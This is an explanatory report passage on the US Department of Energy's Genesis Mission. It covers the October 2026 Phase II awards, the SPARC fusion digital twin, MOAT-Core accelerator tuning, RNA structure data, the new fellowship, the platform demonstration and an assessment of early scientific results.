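On 8 October, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I awards. The Phase II awards average $13.25 million, close to the $15 million maximum. The table lists nine of them, with DOE's descriptions.

| Leader | Subject | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Fusion | A digital twin of the SPARC device |
| University of California San Diego | RNA | Five times as much structural data for training models |
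| MIT | Particle physics | Faster calculations of how quarks interact |
| University of California Irvine | Geothermal energy | Agents that map and manage deep reservoirs |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Critical minerals | Better electrochemical extraction of rare earths |
| University of Washington | Enzymes | Models that predict and design working enzymes |
| Fermilab | Microchips | Fast design of chips for space, radiation and extreme cold |
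| Berkeley Lab | Particle accelerators | A shared system for design and autonomous operation (MOAT-Core) |
| Harvard | Quantum computing | Error correction suited to scientific problems |

Argonne's work on scientific software also won a Phase II award, and Brookhaven's $14 million grid model is probably another.

The July and October awards total at least $409 million, but DOE had offered only $293.76 million in the call. It has not explained the difference. The Phase II total probably includes money for the second and third years, which Congress has not yet provided.

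DOE counts 297 projects in the mission's first year, but 278 and 18 make 296. The missing project is probably a Phase II award that DOE made separately. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that Nvidia is working on "all 14" Phase II projects, while the October awards and the nuclear project make only 13. One more would bring the total to 297, with 14 Phase II and 283 Phase I projects.

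### A digital twin for SPARC

SPARC is an experimental fusion device that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, is building in Massachusetts. It uses strong magnets to hold a hot plasma in the shape of a ring. The company hopes to demonstrate energy gain by 2028. Physicists measure the gain as

Q = fusion power / heating power

where the heating power is what the equipment puts into the plasma. If 25 megawatts of heating produced 50 megawatts of fusion power, Q would be 2. No magnetic device has yet reached a Q of 1.

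Commonwealth, MIT, Nvidia and other partners are building the twin to help operators choose their experiments. SPARC will run in pulses of about ten seconds, and the twin could be used between them in a loop like this:

1. The twin predicts how the plasma would behave under many combinations of magnet current, fuel and heating.
2. The operators choose a promising and safe combination and run a pulse.
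3. Software compares the sensor readings with the prediction.
4. The team corrects the twin, for instance if heat escaped faster than expected, and uses it to plan the next pulse.

Full simulations of the plasma's turbulence are too slow to run in the minutes between pulses, so the digital twin will need faster surrogate models.

SPARC's first pulses will be the hardest to predict, because there will be no earlier data from the device. SPARC should also reach conditions that older devices never did. About a fifth of the fusion power stays in the plasma as heat, so at a Q of 5 the fusion reactions heat the plasma as much as the equipment does. The plasma then partly controls its own temperature, and a model trained only on data from devices with a Q below 1 may get this wrong.

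Gil hopes that the twin will help SPARC reach energy gain within weeks or months of starting. He said that Lawrence Livermore, the only laboratory to have achieved fusion energy gain, needed nearly 20 years from the beginning of its effort. The comparison is generous to SPARC, because Livermore took about 13 years from its laser facility's first experiments in 2009 to its success in 2022. Livermore also used lasers instead of magnets. A quick success at SPARC would not by itself prove that the twin was responsible, because the device's designers expected it to reach energy gain anyway. A better test would be whether the twin's predictions, recorded before each pulse, are more accurate than those of the team's older software.

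### MOAT-Core: from answering questions to running accelerators

MOAT-Core continues the work of the accelerator team MOAT, whose agent Osprey already helps operators find data and write analysis programs. DOE wants the new project to produce a system that several laboratories share and that can design particle accelerators and run them autonomously.

Running an accelerator requires finding good settings for many magnets at once. With 20 magnets and ten possible settings for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Trying them all at one per second would take about three trillion years.

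A common solution is *Bayesian optimisation*, although DOE doesn't specify which method MOAT-Core will use. A model predicts the beam quality μ for each combination of settings, along with its uncertainty σ. The program then tries the combination with the highest value of

μ + κσ

where κ sets how much the program favours settings it knows little about. Suppose one combination has a predicted quality of 90, give or take 2, and another has 85, give or take 10. With κ = 1 they score 92 and 95, so the program tries the second. It may turn out worse, but the measurement will improve the model much more. With κ = 0, the program would always choose the setting that already looked best and might never find a better one.

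On a real machine, the program also needs firm limits, because an experiment with the magnets could send the beam into the wall. Laboratories have good reason to share this work, since the rules for stopping an agent and recording what it did can be similar everywhere, even though the magnets differ.

The shared models may be harder to build. A model trained to tune one accelerator might speed up tuning on a second, or it might suggest the wrong settings because the second machine responds differently. DOE could test this by counting the measurements the tuning program needs to reach a given beam quality, with and without the training from the first machine.

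### RNA structures

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and U. Cells use it to carry instructions for making proteins. The chain also folds back on itself, because A tends to pair with U, and G with C, and the resulting shape can control what the RNA does. Some RNAs in bacteria change shape when they bind a particular molecule, which switches a gene on or off. A biologist who could design such switches might make a microbe produce a chemical only when it has enough food, or help a crop respond to drought.

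Models that predict RNA structure have far less training data than AlphaFold did. Structures containing only RNA make up about 1% of the Protein Data Bank. The San Diego team plans to expand the RNA structure database fivefold and train models on it.

Under the scaling law described earlier in this history of AI for science, five times the data could reduce the part of the error above the floor by 55% if the exponent b is 0.5, but by only 15% if b is 0.1. Nobody can know which value is closer until the team trains models on portions of the data.

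DOE's short description doesn't specify how the RNA data are collected, which also affects how useful they are. Finding the exact positions of an RNA's atoms requires slow methods such as X-ray crystallography. In chemical mapping, which is cheaper, researchers apply a chemical that reacts with unpaired bases and then detect where it reacted. This can cover thousands of RNAs at once, but it shows only which bases are paired, not where each atom is. If most of the new entries come from chemical mapping, they would help more with predicting how an RNA folds than with designing one to bind a particular molecule.

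Of the three projects, this one comes closest to repeating what made AlphaFold possible. Even if its own models perform poorly, other researchers could use the data.

### "Super Intelligence" and the new fellowship

In October, DOE began using "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". In July, Gil had spoken of what is possible "when AI and science advance together". In the October announcement, he said the Phase II teams had shown what is possible when "SI" is integrated with scientific expertise. The White House had unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" at the end of September. DOE adopted the term about a week later, in a package of announcements that *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) summarises. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, adopted it the same day, as Constantin reported.

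Only the name seems to have changed. DOE uses "superintelligence" for any AI in the mission, including specialised models of magnets and microbes, whereas researchers usually reserve the word for a system that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. Some of the winning projects still have "AI" in their titles. The difference in terms between DOE's July and October documents is therefore not evidence of a new kind of system.

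The package also included the Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship, for about 100 doctoral students who would learn both AI and a scientific or engineering subject. Fellows will spend time at a DOE laboratory or user facility and at a company, and should finish in four years, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). An American doctorate in science typically takes five or six years, and the two placements will take up some of the fellows' four.

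DOE plans to spend up to $100 million on the fellowship, or about $1 million per student. Stipends and tuition cost much less than that, so the money will presumably also pay for new courses at the universities or for later groups of students. DOE has planned only $20 million for 2027, and the rest depends on Congress. The first group would be 0.1% of the 100,000 scientists and engineers whom Gil wants to train within a decade, so most will have to come from cheaper programmes.

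Two smaller efforts address weaknesses in the mission's plans. DOE will spend $30 million over three years on four robotics testbeds at the laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The testbeds could speed up physical work, which faster models do not. DOE also started an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to support the goal of doubling scientific productivity.

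### The platform's first demonstration

The platform's first public demonstration was a recorded video shown at the July summit, a month before the executive order's deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience applauded, although some people were a little disappointed not to see the system running live. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital ‘P’ here today."

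The video showed three main functions:

- **A single login.** Users sign in with an account from their own institution, whether it is a laboratory, a university or a company.
- **The Model Access Gateway.** Users choose an AI model and receive a key, a string of characters that their programs send with each request. They can start at once and don't have to arrange a contract with the model's developer.
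- **Connected tools.** Users can combine simulation agents, laboratory datasets and their own software in one workflow.

Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge, whose team worked closely on the demonstration, said the single login had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. The login was still incomplete that month, so the video showed how the platform was meant to work for a new user. Not every facility worked that way yet.

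The executive order called for the platform to be shown working on one of the challenges, and it is doubtful whether the video did this. A recording can show that the software ran once under conditions the developers chose, but not how often the workflow fails or whether outsiders could repeat it. DOE does not seem to have published a test of either since.

The main users of the platform are the teams that won awards. Other scientists can get access by joining one of those teams, but not by signing up on their own. In September, the Department of Energy still wrote that the mission "is building" the platform. According to EconoTimes, Gil expects 15 federal agencies to bring their own funding and researchers to the platform in 2027. That would be a much harder test of the login system and the supply of computer time.

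On 7 August, DOE also launched an initiative to produce its own models for science. These will be "open-weight", meaning anyone can download, run and adapt them. The company Arcee is helping to develop the first, Genesis-Science-1. It is unclear whether the finished model is available yet.

The reason is partly cost. Gil estimates that about 75% of the tokens that the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers use will have to come from open models. If an open model cost a tenth as much per token as a commercial one, using open models for that share would cut the total bill by about two-thirds compared with using only commercial models. It would also make the laboratories less dependent on any one company's permission. They could still use the best commercial models for the most difficult work.

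### Scientific results so far

In February 2026, Gil told FedScoop that the mission would "show quite a lot of results this year". By December it had a platform, 297 projects and large pledges from companies, but far fewer scientific results. Most of the measured results came from work that began before the mission.

Even a nine-month project that started on the day of the July announcement would not end until late April 2027, and the Phase II projects run for three years. The results that DOE and its partners have credited to the mission therefore come mainly from older projects and the early science teams. The table lists the clearest examples.

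| Result | Baseline | Reported gain | Where it appeared | Began before the mission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent prepares accelerator experiments (Berkeley) | Usual preparation time | About 100 times faster | Paper, 2025 | Yes |
| FM4NPP finds particle tracks (Brookhaven) | Best specialised model, 91.8% of tracks | 96.1% of tracks | Paper, 2025 | Yes |
| MALA predicts electrons in materials (Sandia) | Standard method, 2,000 atoms | Over 5,000 times faster | Industry award, 2023 | Yes |
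| MAIQMag infers magnetic interactions (Oak Ridge) | – | Estimates with their uncertainty | Paper and code, 2026 | Unclear |
| AMP2 identifies microbial pathways (PNNL) | – | Done in two months | Laboratory article, 2026 | Instrument yes, finding no |
| Materials simulation and reporting (Argonne and Nvidia) | Weeks of work | Days | Nvidia blog post, 2026 | Unclear |

The first three results have the best baselines. The mission deserves no credit for their original gains, but some for the work that followed. Osprey, the successor to Berkeley's agent, has spread to eight facilities, and Brookhaven's physicists have tested their model on harder problems. The platform is meant to spread good tools, which could raise productivity more than building another prototype would. But DOE would have to measure the time saved at each new facility, because the gain in Berkeley's original experiment may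 not carry over.

The magnet and microbe results are newer, but neither includes a speed-up that could count towards a doubling. MAIQMag's paper is still useful to other physicists, since they can run the code and check the estimates. PNNL's finding is harder to judge without knowing how long the same search would have taken by hand.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) lists three-minute talks on "real, recent progress" in mathematics, imaging, the power grid and national security. Talks that short can introduce a result but leave little time to explain baselines or methods.

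Argonne's materials project may be the most relevant to the mission's goal, even though its speed-up is the smallest in the table. Ian Buck of Nvidia said that the project cuts work on simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. If three weeks became three days, that would be a sevenfold gain across several stages of a project. By Amdahl's law, this can shorten the whole project more than a 5,000-fold gain in one short calculation. However, Nvidia sells the chips that the project uses, and Buck gave no exact times. Argonne could settle the question by publishing how long the same study took with and without the new system, including the time people spent checking its output.
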